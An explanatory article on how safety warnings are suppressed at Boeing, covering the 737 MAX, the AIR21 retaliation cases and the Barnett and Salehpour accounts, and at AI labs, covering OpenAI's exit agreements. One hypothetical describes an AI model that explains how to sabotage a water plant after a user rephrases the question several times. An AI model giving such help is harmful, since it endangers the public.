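# How Boeing and AI labs have suppressed engineers' warnings

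## How a warning can be stopped inside a company

Engineers at Boeing and researchers at AI companies such as OpenAI have said that their employers ignored their safety warnings, punished them for speaking up, or used contracts to keep them quiet. The best-known accusations against Boeing concern the 737 MAX airliner. Two of these planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Many of the warnings at AI companies concern harms that have not happened yet, so nobody can check them against an accident. The companies dispute much of this. What an outsider can conclude depends on whether the available evidence is a lawsuit, a contract, a resignation or a staff survey.

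Internal dissent is a disagreement or warning that an employee raises inside the organization. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. The two overlap, since an engineer who writes to the company's own safety office may be doing both. Retaliation means harming an employee's job, pay or prospects because they raised a concern. Most disputes are about whether that was the employer's reason, since employers also dismiss people and deny them promotions for ordinary reasons.

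Companies can use two kinds of contract clause to silence people. A confidentiality clause forbids disclosing the company's non-public information, and most companies with trade secrets have a legitimate use for one. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. For example, a former employee who writes that the company's published safety plan is too weak would breach a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality clause.

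### Boeing, the 737 MAX and the FAA

In 2011, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened where certification rules require a smooth feel. Boeing's engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they settled on software called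 the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but before the crashes MCAS read only one of them at a time. A single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down in normal flight, then push it down again after the pilots corrected it. On 29 October 2018, this happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, it happened four times in about six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and to its customers.

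The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot in the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings that had appeared during the flight but didn't mention cutting the power, so the next crew never learned the remedy, even though no manager had suppressed it.

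For more than 50 years, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for part of its certification work. Since 2005 it has done so through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) calls the company the "ODA holder" and the group of employees who perform the approved functions on the FAA's behalf the "ODA unit". During the MAX's development, the FAA called the Boeing employees in this role authorized representatives. About 1,500 of them checked designs or aircraft for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 42 or 45 staff, by different counts. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

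Under the older system, each company designee dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under ODA, Boeing appoints and manages the representatives, and its managers and advisers stand between them and the FAA's specialists. This spares the FAA many queries, but a representative's concern has to pass through more people to reach it. Pressure from the employer that interferes with a representative's independent judgment is called undue pressure. The regulations offer some protection. The company must give representatives sufficient authority and ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect their work for the FAA. But the duty to notify the FAA of a potentially unsafe condition in an approved product falls on the company, and committee staff found no specific requirement for individual representatives to take their concerns to the FAA.

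The arrangement continued after the crashes, with interruptions. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the documents that clear each finished aircraft to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. The FAA (2025) returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025 and said its inspectors would check that Boeing employees could report safety issues without fear of retribution. The FAA (2026) restored the rest from 20 July 2026, saying that production quality had looked much the same over eight months whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. That comparison is good evidence about workmanship but provides little evidence about whether mechanics feel free to complain.

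### AI labs

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent of the authorized representative. No US agency certifies models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, so there is no certification work to delegate. A lab's own staff, who answer only to the lab, test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, sometimes with help from invited outsiders. The lab's executives then decide whether to release it.

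In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the labs knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help them much, because those protections centre on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer can report a breach of an FAA rule, but a researcher who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous to release often has no rule to cite. California and the European Union have since imposed some duties on AI developers, though binding safety rules remain few compared with those for airliners.

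AI labs pay their staff largely in equity that vests, meaning that employees earn it in stages over several years. If a company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, people with vested equity usually cannot sell it until the company arranges or permits a sale. This can give a lab power over former employees long after they leave.

### Four points at which a warning can stop

A warning starts with an employee who notices a danger, and it succeeds when someone with the power to act has heard and considered it. It can stop at any of four points along the way, and the evidence left behind depends on where it stopped.

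Sometimes nobody gives the warning. For example, a technician at a maker of aircraft seats might notice that a latch fails to lock in cold weather. If a colleague reported something similar last year and never heard back, the technician may just bend the latch into shape and move on to the next seat, leaving no record of the danger.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, named the collective form of this behaviour. The two New York University management scholars wanted to know why whole workforces, and not just a few timid people, withhold what they know about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account, describes employees who come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile, or both. Morrison and Milliken traced this belief to managers. People dislike criticism, and they tend to find it less accurate and more threatening from subordinates than from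 a boss. Many managers also assume, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who think this way seldom ask for feedback, and they treat objections as resistance to change. Employees discuss what they have seen and conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless. Executives, hearing no objections, may then mistake the silence for consensus.

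Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be common in tall hierarchies and in companies that compete on low cost. That describes a large manufacturer under price pressure fairly well, but a young AI lab less well. They built their model from earlier research and did not test it. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, and 85 percent said they had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. This suggests that silence is common, but the sample was small and the figure combines concerns of every size, so it doesn't show how often employees keep quiet about something that could kill somebody.

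A warning can also stop after someone has voiced it, because managers do not pass it to their superiors or do not act on it. Suppose a tester at an AI lab finds that a new model will explain how to sabotage a water plant if the user rephrases the question a few times. The tester's manager agrees that this is worrying, but has to fit eleven findings onto one slide for the executives who will decide on the launch. The manager writes "some robustness issues, under review", so the warning never reaches the executives. This at least leaves a paper trail, and anyone who later obtains the tester's message and the slide can compare them.

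An employer can also punish the person who spoke. For example, a structural engineer who refuses to sign off a wing bracket might get their first poor rating in twelve years at the next review, and then a transfer to a project that doesn't involve aircraft. Somebody else may then sign off the bracket. The transfer affects later warnings more than this one, because everyone in the office has watched it happen and some will decide to keep quiet next time.

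Finally, the company can keep the warning from reaching outsiders. Suppose a researcher resigns from a lab after its board has heard and dismissed a concern about security. To receive severance pay, the researcher signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. A month later, a journalist asks whether the lab's public statements about security are accurate, and the researcher declines to comment. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements went further than this hypothetical one by putting vested equity at stake.

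That last example combines exit and voice, which the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint more forceful. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses the critics it most needed. AI researchers can probably leave more easily, since rival labs compete to hire them, while an engineer who has spent twenty years on one family of airliners has fewer places to go.

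Resigning is also a poor signal on its own. Management learns that somebody was unhappy but not why, and the public learns even less. A resignation becomes a warning only when the employee explains it, which a non-disparagement clause forbids.

### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything the public knows about such warnings comes from the ones that got out. These are not a fair sample, because the more thoroughly a company silences its staff, the fewer of its cases become public.

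At each of two imaginary companies, engineers notice 100 hazards in a year. At the first, the engineers report all 100. Managers fix 90 and overrule the engineers on the other 10 after a proper hearing, and three of the overruled engineers go to the newspapers. At the second, engineers keep 70 hazards to themselves, managers suppress reports of the other 30, and everybody has signed a non-disparagement clause. A newspaper reader would see three scandals at the first company and none at the second.

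Disasters also skew which warnings become public. After the MAX crashes, committee staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. No comparable accident inquiry has obtained an AI lab's files, so a shortage of damning messages from the labs is weak evidence that nobody wrote any. Investigators who know which part failed also look for messages about that part. Any large aircraft programme generates many questions, and those about parts that never failed stay in the archive. Without them, nobody can tell how unusual it was for Boeing to dismiss a question.

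Warnings that worked are the hardest to find. In March 2016, on one of the MAX's first test flights, the pilot unknowingly tripped a badly designed switch that cut off fuel to one engine, shutting it down. A former employee told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that some senior officials were reluctant to fix the switch properly, but that Boeing eventually did. The episode came to light because the staff were investigating the MAX's two fatal crashes.

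Managers can also consider a warning fairly and overrule it, which can look just like suppression to the employee who raised it. To tell the two apart, one would want to know whether competent people examined the evidence, whether they gave reasons, and whether the employee could take the matter further without being penalized. Most of that information is in the company's files, and even the files may not settle the question. In 2016, for instance, a Boeing representative questioned MCAS's repeated activation, and colleagues reviewed the point and closed it without telling the FAA. Hindsight is of limited help, because reviewers can weigh a warning honestly and get it wrong, and managers can suppress a warning that was mistaken anyway.

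Employees, too, can find it hard to tell whether a colleague was punished for dissent. Morrison and Milliken gave the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the reason and spread the story until most people believe that the company punishes critics. That belief will keep them quiet even if they are wrong about the promotion.

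## What became of Boeing's whistleblowers

Colleagues can only guess why someone who voiced dissent missed a promotion, but a judge in a retaliation case can order the company to hand over evidence. US aviation workers have had a legal procedure for bringing such cases since 2000. The best-known claim against Boeing, by the quality manager John Barnett, had been in that procedure for seven years when he died. It ended in a confidential settlement, so no judge ruled on whether the company had punished him.

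### How AIR21 works

The procedure is part of a law known as AIR21. The law first protected employees of airlines and their contractors, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers after the MAX crashes. Complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Under the current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, a company may not dismiss employees, or worsen their pay or conditions, because they told the company or the government about a violation or "alleged violation" of aviation safety rules. Employees have 90 days from the company's action to complain.

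The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (2003), still refer only to airlines and their contractors. To get an investigation, an employee must point to facts suggesting that:

- the employee made a protected report;
- the employer knew about the report, or suspected it;
- the employer then took an adverse action, meaning something that harmed the employee at work;
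- the report contributed to that action.

Timing is normally enough to suggest the last of these. If a company demotes a mechanic a week after learning of the mechanic's report, OSHA will usually investigate.

To win under AIR21's contributing-factor test, a worker need only show that the protected report played some part in the employer's action, even if other reasons did too. The employer can still escape liability by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard of proof than the worker has to meet.

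Suppose a parts inspector has missed nine morning briefings since January. In May the inspector tells the FAA that a torque wrench is out of calibration. In June the manager dismisses the inspector and, in an email to the personnel office, complains about both the briefings and "that FAA business". The report to the FAA clearly contributed to the dismissal. The company could still win if its records showed that it had dismissed three other inspectors for missing eight or nine briefings. If a colleague had missed fourteen and kept the job, its defence would probably fail.

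OSHA is supposed to finish its investigation in 60 days. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the evidence afresh. Appeals go to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court. A worker who wins can get the job back, with back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs. Under AIR21, the judge rules on what the company did to the worker and cannot order repairs to an aircraft.

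Workers win some of these cases and lose others. Ryan reported in *Nicholas Air Loses Appeal in Whistleblower Case* (2026) that a federal court left in place a Labor Department ruling that a private-jet operator had retaliated against a captain-in-training who reported safety concerns. FordHarrison's *Airline Industry Alert* (2019) reports that a judge dismissed a former Delta pilot's claim after a trial.

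### John Barnett

Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, the last six or so as a quality manager at the 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. According to Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), managers there pressed him not to record defects, to keep production on schedule. He described titanium slivers up to three inches long falling from floor fasteners onto wiring, and mechanics taking parts out of one aircraft to complete another without paperwork. In 2016 he found that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles did not fire when activated.

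Barnett alleged that managers responded to these reports by lowering his ratings, taking him off investigations, humiliating him in meetings and blocking his transfers to other parts of Boeing. He filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017, went on medical leave a week later and retired early that March. The complaint describes the retirement as a constructive discharge, meaning that the employer made conditions so bad that leaving amounted to dismissal.

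Outsiders checked a few of the technical claims. The BBC reported in March 2024 that an FAA review in early 2017 had upheld some of Barnett's concerns, finding that the factory could not locate at least 53 parts it had recorded as defective. Boeing acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had not worked properly, but denied fitting any of them to aircraft. Barnett claimed in his complaint that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would fail. That seems too strong, since the bottles he tested came from an area for parts the factory had set aside, and could have had a much higher failure rate than those on finished aircraft.

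One episode from the complaint shows how the legal steps would have applied. Barnett alleged that in September 2016 his manager took a defective part out of a scrap bin and gave it to production to install without documentation. Barnett's team tried to stop this, and he reported it to human resources. AIR21 protects employees who tell their employer that an undocumented part is about to go onto an aircraft. Boeing knew about Barnett's report, since its ethics office contacted him and, by his account, substantiated what he said.

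The adverse action was the denial of a transfer to the 737 propulsion division in North Charleston. According to the complaint, quality managers there chose Barnett, but a few hours later one of the people involved said that somebody had overruled the choice. He passed on the explanation that "John Barnett is not going anywhere." Barnett kept his post and pay, but losing a transfer that offered better prospects can still count as harm.

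It is harder to tell whether the report contributed to the refusal. The refusal came soon after the report, which supports Barnett's case. The remark suggests that somebody objected to him personally, but he heard it second-hand, and it doesn't mention the scrap-bin report. Formal rules of evidence don't apply in these hearings, so a judge could have considered the remark and decided how much weight to give it. Boeing would then have needed a convincing reason for the refusal. A rule that kept every quality manager in place during a staff shortage might have been enough, if the company had also applied it to people who never complained. Boeing's own investigators looked into the propulsion job and told Barnett in January 2017 that his complaint was unsubstantiated, but their conclusion would not have bound the judge.

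The 90-day limit was also a problem, because Barnett filed on 16 January 2017 and the window reached back only to 18 October 2016. The propulsion refusal seems to fall just inside it. Most of the other events he described happened earlier, including a 2014 performance review that rated him below the company's threshold for satisfactory work. He argued that all of it formed one continuing hostile work environment, relying on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that repeated conduct of this kind can be a single unlawful practice.

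Some of that older material was in writing, which is unusual for evidence of motive. Barnett was marked down in his 2014 review for using email to raise process violations, and under a corrective action plan he had to "stop using e-mail to argue or stress a point or quality requirement." His job was to make sure that people recorded defects, and he said that leaders wanted nothing in email so that they could later deny having known, although a manager might also reasonably have been tired of long email arguments. Barnett also said that someone told him in January 2017 that his name was on a list headed "Quality Managers to get rid of". The list had 49 names on it, so unless most of those managers had also been raising concerns, it suggests a purge with some broader purpose than retaliation.

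Barnett's case moved slowly. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024) lists the orders, the first of which assigned the case to a judge in February 2021, four years after Barnett complained. In 2022 the judge refused Boeing's request to throw out part of the case and dismissed Boeing's claim against Barnett for breach of contract. In 2023 the judge twice ordered Boeing to hand over at least some of the evidence Barnett had requested. These rulings let the case continue but did not decide whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

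Barnett died on 9 March 2024, before he had finished giving a deposition in the case. In May, the Charleston Police Department concluded that he had taken his own life, as Tully reported in *Superlawyer David Boies expected to hit Boeing with wrongful-death suit* (2025).

His family carried on the AIR21 case, and in March 2025 they also sued Boeing over his death. FLYING's *Whistleblower’s Wrongful Death Lawsuit Ends in Settlement With Boeing* reports their allegation that "retaliation, harassment and maltreatment" drove him to suicide. This claim was much harder to prove than the AIR21 one, because the family had to show that Boeing's actions led to Barnett's death as well as connecting his reports to how Boeing treated him at work. Their lawyer David Boies told Tully that he expected a trial.

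The two sides announced a settlement in May 2025, before Boeing had filed an answer in court, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*. Claims Journal (2025) reported the terms that became public in September. Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 for the wrongful-death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs. A separate confidential agreement would end all the other claims, including the AIR21 case, and the parties asked a federal judge to approve the arrangement. Boeing denied that its actions had contributed to Barnett's injury or death, and said it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised several years earlier.

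The $50,000 is poor evidence of how strong the case was, because it excludes whatever Boeing paid under the confidential agreement. In addition, companies settle weak claims to save on legal fees and strong ones to keep documents and witnesses out of a public hearing.

### Sam Salehpour

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate hearing on 17 April 2024 that workers were improperly filling gaps between aircraft sections and had jumped on parts to make them line up. His complaints concerned the 787 and the 777. He said that when he kept objecting, supervisors stopped him from attending meetings and moved him to another division, and that one of them berated him by phone for 40 minutes at a time (Rogelberg, 2024, *Boeing changes its tune on whistleblowers after retaliation allegations and deaths*). "I was told, frankly, to shut up," he testified. Quartz reported that his lawyer,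 Debra Katz, had said before the hearing that someone threatened him with physical violence.

Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation, and it also disputed Salehpour's engineering claims. Shortly before the hearing, the company told reporters that neither 165,000 simulated flights on a 787 test airframe nor inspections of several hundred 787s in service had revealed fatigue in the composite structure. The in-service inspections are more relevant because those aircraft had gone through the assembly process that Salehpour was criticizing. But they are limited evidence against a warning about damage that might take decades to appear. Neither result is evidence about why his managers moved him.

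Salehpour gave his account to a Senate panel, where lying can be a crime, so it deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint. But the panel could not rule on a retaliation claim, so it did not have to decide whether his reports contributed to the transfer or whether Boeing would have moved him anyway.

Less than two weeks later, the head of the 787 programme, Scott Stocker, sent employees a memo praising a colleague who had noticed a problem during a test where the wing joins the body. Boeing had investigated, found that several employees had not completed required tests, and told the FAA. Stocker wrote that the company would "celebrate" the man who spoke up. Rogelberg reported that the FAA opened an investigation. This warning was easier for managers to welcome than Salehpour's, because it concerned employees who had skipped tests, while Salehpour was accusing his own supervisors.

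### The two authorized representatives

In April 2024, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), a union that represents Boeing engineers, accused the company of retaliating against two authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who check designs for the FAA. *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (Gates, 2024) gives both the union's and Boeing's accounts.

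In 2022 Boeing was fitting new avionics, the electronic systems that pilots use to fly and navigate, to the 777 and 787. The two engineers said the company had to redo some earlier analysis, citing an FAA advisory updated in 2013. According to SPEEA, managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After six months of argument, the FAA sided with the engineers, and Boeing redid the analysis.

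In mid-2023 both engineers received poor performance reviews, which reduce pay rises and chances of promotion. SPEEA said the reviews were identical. It also said the engineers' manager had admitted in a meeting to rating them badly at the request of managers on the 777 and 787 programmes, who had lost the argument and had to resubmit the analysis. One engineer left Boeing. The other complained through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system, whose staff closed the case.

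Boeing denied retaliating. It said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses, reviewed the documents and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. When SPEEA asked to read the investigators' report, Boeing said that giving it to anyone except the FAA would depart from its normal practice.

If the manager did say what SPEEA claims, that is better evidence than anything in Barnett's scrap-bin episode, because it directly links the poor reviews to the dispute. The identical reviews also suggest this link, since two people seldom have exactly the same faults, and a reviewer who gives them the same bad assessment is probably thinking about something they did together. Boeing might reply that the other managers had objected to the engineers' behavior during those six months, not to their conclusions. A judge would need the reviews, the emails between the managers, and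 the engineers' earlier ratings to decide between these explanations.

An AIR21 claim would have been weak at the first step because FAA advisories are not binding. They describe an accepted way of complying with a rule. Boeing could therefore have argued that its managers had violated nothing and that the engineers had not reported a violation. The engineers could have answered that the design would not meet the binding regulation without the new analysis, and the FAA's decision to back them would have helped.

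SPEEA did not take that route when it went public. It complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law, but it was seeking access to the investigators' report, and the complaint would not have settled whether Boeing retaliated. The FAA had its own reason to investigate, because punishing an authorized representative for a technical judgment could amount to undue pressure. It told Gates in April 2024 that it was investigating.

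### What Congress and the FAA added

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, collected the accounts of seven named people. Three had worked at Boeing, including the former manager Ed Pierson and the former engineer Curtis Ewbank, and the rest came from the FAA and the engine maker GE. Staff interviewed them several times over months and used some of their suggestions when drafting the safety law that Congress passed in December 2020.

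The third Boeing employee, Martin Bickeboeller, made the technical complaint that outsiders most clearly confirmed. His job was to check that the 787's suppliers built what Boeing's engineers had specified. In 2008 he found that some parts on the engineers' list for the wing were missing from the factory's list and from the wing itself. He filed internal complaints in 2009, and the FAA later confirmed the mismatch. In 2014 he complained to the agency about another supplier. It substantiated that claim too and required Boeing to correct the problems.

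Bickeboeller said that Boeing removed him from the 787 programme before the FAA certified its production in 2011, and that he received poor evaluations. He told the committee that managers took him off assignments whenever the rules conflicted with the delivery schedule. The report calls this retaliation. But the FAA's investigation covered suppliers and paperwork, and the committee's account of why Boeing reassigned him comes from Bickeboeller himself. Boeing might have had another explanation that it never had to defend in court.

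Richard Kucera, who did inspections for the FAA at GE, found 20 to 30 discrepancies in the engine GE was developing for Boeing's 777X. GE had to resolve them before production approval. He said his supervisor then threatened to fire him. GE also put him on a "coaching plan", which he gave to the committee. Kucera read the plan as making him responsible for getting engines through the same inspections he was supposed to judge independently.

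The committee also published part of a mid-2021 FAA inquiry at Boeing. The agency interviewed 32 people who worked there, and 35 percent of those who responded to its survey had concerns about undue influence. That is about eleven people if the respondents were the same 32. The group is too small to estimate how common the problem was among the roughly 1,400 Boeing staff with FAA duties, but the agency thought it serious enough to plan a survey of all those staff.

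At another Senate hearing, on 18 June 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, how many employees the company had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. Calhoun said that he didn't have the number to hand, but that he knew it happened. Some news reports treated this as an admission that Boeing retaliates against whistleblowers. It may have been, but he could also have meant that Boeing fires people for retaliating. Either reading implies that some retaliation occurred, since Boeing would have had to find cases of it before firing anyone for it, but neither supports a particular employee's claim.

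In September 2025, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of them concerned quality control at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. In one case, a member of Boeing's ODA unit, which does certification work for the FAA, had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the applicable standards. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed this person to approve the aircraft anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties.

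The FAA made this allegation, so it did not depend on an employee being willing to sue. The proposed fine is an accusation, which Boeing can contest. The allegation concerns pressure to change a decision, which can be illegal even if nobody punishes the employee for refusing. The $3.1 million fine covered hundreds of alleged violations, so its size doesn't measure how seriously the FAA took this one.

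### Being right and being punished

AIR21 covers reports of alleged violations, and judges generally ask whether the employee reasonably believed that something was wrong. A retaliation claim's legal strength therefore doesn't depend on whether the technical warning turns out to be correct, though people often assume it does.

An engineer can be wrong about a hazard and still have a good retaliation claim. Suppose an engineer warns that a seat bracket will crack within 5,000 flights, but it holds through 60,000 in a laboratory test. The engineer still has a good claim if a manager has meanwhile blocked the engineer's promotion and written in the file, "not until the emails to the FAA stop". A correct warning, in turn, doesn't make a later layoff retaliation. Suppose a mechanic correctly reports a hydraulic leak, and the company thanks the mechanic and fixes it. Eight months later the company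 closes the entire night shift and lays off 200 people, including the mechanic. Nothing in those events suggests that the report led to the layoff.

A warning's accuracy can still matter as evidence, because a manager has more reason to want an employee gone when the employee's warning is expensive, embarrassing and correct. The FAA's support for the two SPEEA engineers made their position costly for the 777 and 787 managers, so it is relevant to motive. But it can't establish what those managers asked for in the engineers' performance reviews.

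### How the claims ended

Readers can tell little about the outcome of a case from the word "whistleblower" in a headline, as several other Boeing cases show. In March 2024 an NLRB judge found that Boeing had laid off flight instructors because they were in a union, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Punished Unionized Pilots With Layoff, NLRB Judge Rules* (2024). The judge found retaliation, but not over a safety report. Boeing contested the ruling before the full board. An older AIR21 claim, *Ferguson v. Boeing*, failed in 2004 when a judge ruled for Boeing without a full hearing. The Department of Labor lists it among cases that then went to the review board.

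Two newer disputes involve Boeing subsidiaries. *Boeing Employee Tentatively Settles Retaliation Suit* (2026) concerns a worker at the company's satellite business in Los Angeles who said it had targeted him for reporting an alleged assault by a senior manager and other suspected violations of state law. In July 2026, Popa reported in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* that a former manager was suing Wisk Aero. The suit alleges that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then fired the manager for reporting it internally.

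| How far the retaliation claim got | Cases |
|---|---|
| A judge upheld it | Unionized flight instructors, 2024 (over union activity; Boeing contested the ruling) |
| A judge rejected it | *Ferguson v. Boeing*, 2004 (then went to the review board) |
| The parties settled | Barnett's AIR21 claim and his family's suit, 2025; satellite employee, 2026 (tentative) |
| An agency was investigating | The two SPEEA engineers, as of April 2024 |
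| Made in public, without a ruling at that point | Bickeboeller, 2021; Salehpour, 2024; Wisk manager, 2026 |

No judge in these cases found that Boeing had punished someone for a safety warning. This is only limited evidence in Boeing's favour, because just two of the claims in the table had reached a ruling. A company has most reason to settle before a hearing when the employee has strong documents, so Boeing's record in court may look better than its conduct was. Boeing may instead have settled weak claims to avoid bad publicity, in which case the number of settlements would make its conduct look worse than it was. Because the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell which happened.

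## OpenAI's exit agreements and what they forbade

In May 2024, journalists obtained the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The company had been asking them to promise never to criticize it, and telling those who hesitated that they could lose equity they had already earned. A contract is easier to judge than a retaliation case because anyone who obtains the text can read what it forbids, whereas a retaliation case usually depends on a manager's motive, which outsiders have to infer.

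The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, a few days after the two leaders of OpenAI's main safety team resigned. Her second Vox article, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones.

### How the agreement worked

OpenAI gave employees equity in the form of "units". The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed this equity required former employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. Employees tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good. OpenAI repeated the requirement in a separation letter, telling departing employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units.

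A release of claims is an ordinary document in which a departing employee promises not to sue over things that happened during the job. Employers commonly offer severance pay in return. OpenAI put its non-disparagement and secrecy terms inside the release, so an employee who knew from the start that there would be a release could still be surprised by its contents.

The key wording appears in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that Adam Scholl co-wrote for LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Departing employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban made no exception for true statements and, according to Piper, lasted for life. Because it covered only statements "reasonably calculated" to harm OpenAI's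 reputation, a researcher who wrote that the company's safety plan had a flaw could argue that the aim was to get it fixed, but might have to make that argument to a judge after OpenAI had sued.

Departing employees also promised to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. So if a former employee declined to comment on safety at OpenAI, a journalist couldn't tell whether they were content, uninterested or afraid of a lawsuit.

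Another term forbade interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. Scholl and his co-author read this as covering almost anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. Hilton's reading seems more natural, but a former employee who wanted to warn an investor about safety might not want to rely on it. Anyone who broke the non-disparagement or confidentiality terms would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

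In practice, people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read it, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within that time. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

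Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer received a second set of documents with a different threat. OpenAI said it would exclude people who didn't sign from future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges for holders of its equity. Someone excluded from every tender offer might own units worth $1 million on paper and be unable to sell any of them for years.

The incorporation documents supported this threat too, by giving OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it had terminated to zero. OpenAI could therefore give up one of these powers and still use others against a critic.

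In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company and still had equity locked up in OpenAI. He said he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it" because it was a huge proportion of his net worth. He didn't accuse OpenAI of threatening him, but someone in his position has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Kokotajlo's choice

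Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. Both estimates are rough because the equity had no market price, and Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value it.

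He wrote in a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c that the equity was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If the $1.7 million in equity was 85 percent, the family had about $2 million in all, and refusing to sign would have left them with about $300,000.

Refusing didn't leave him free to say whatever he liked, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. What he could safely say would have depended on the subject:

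| What he might want to say | If he refused to sign | If he signed |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished test showed that a model was dangerous | No, because of the confidentiality terms he accepted on joining | No |
| OpenAI's published safety plan is too weak | Yes | Not without risking a lawsuit |
| OpenAI asked him to sign a secret agreement | Yes | No |
| A report to the SEC about a possible securities violation | Yes, under a federal rule | Yes under the same rule, though he might not have known it |

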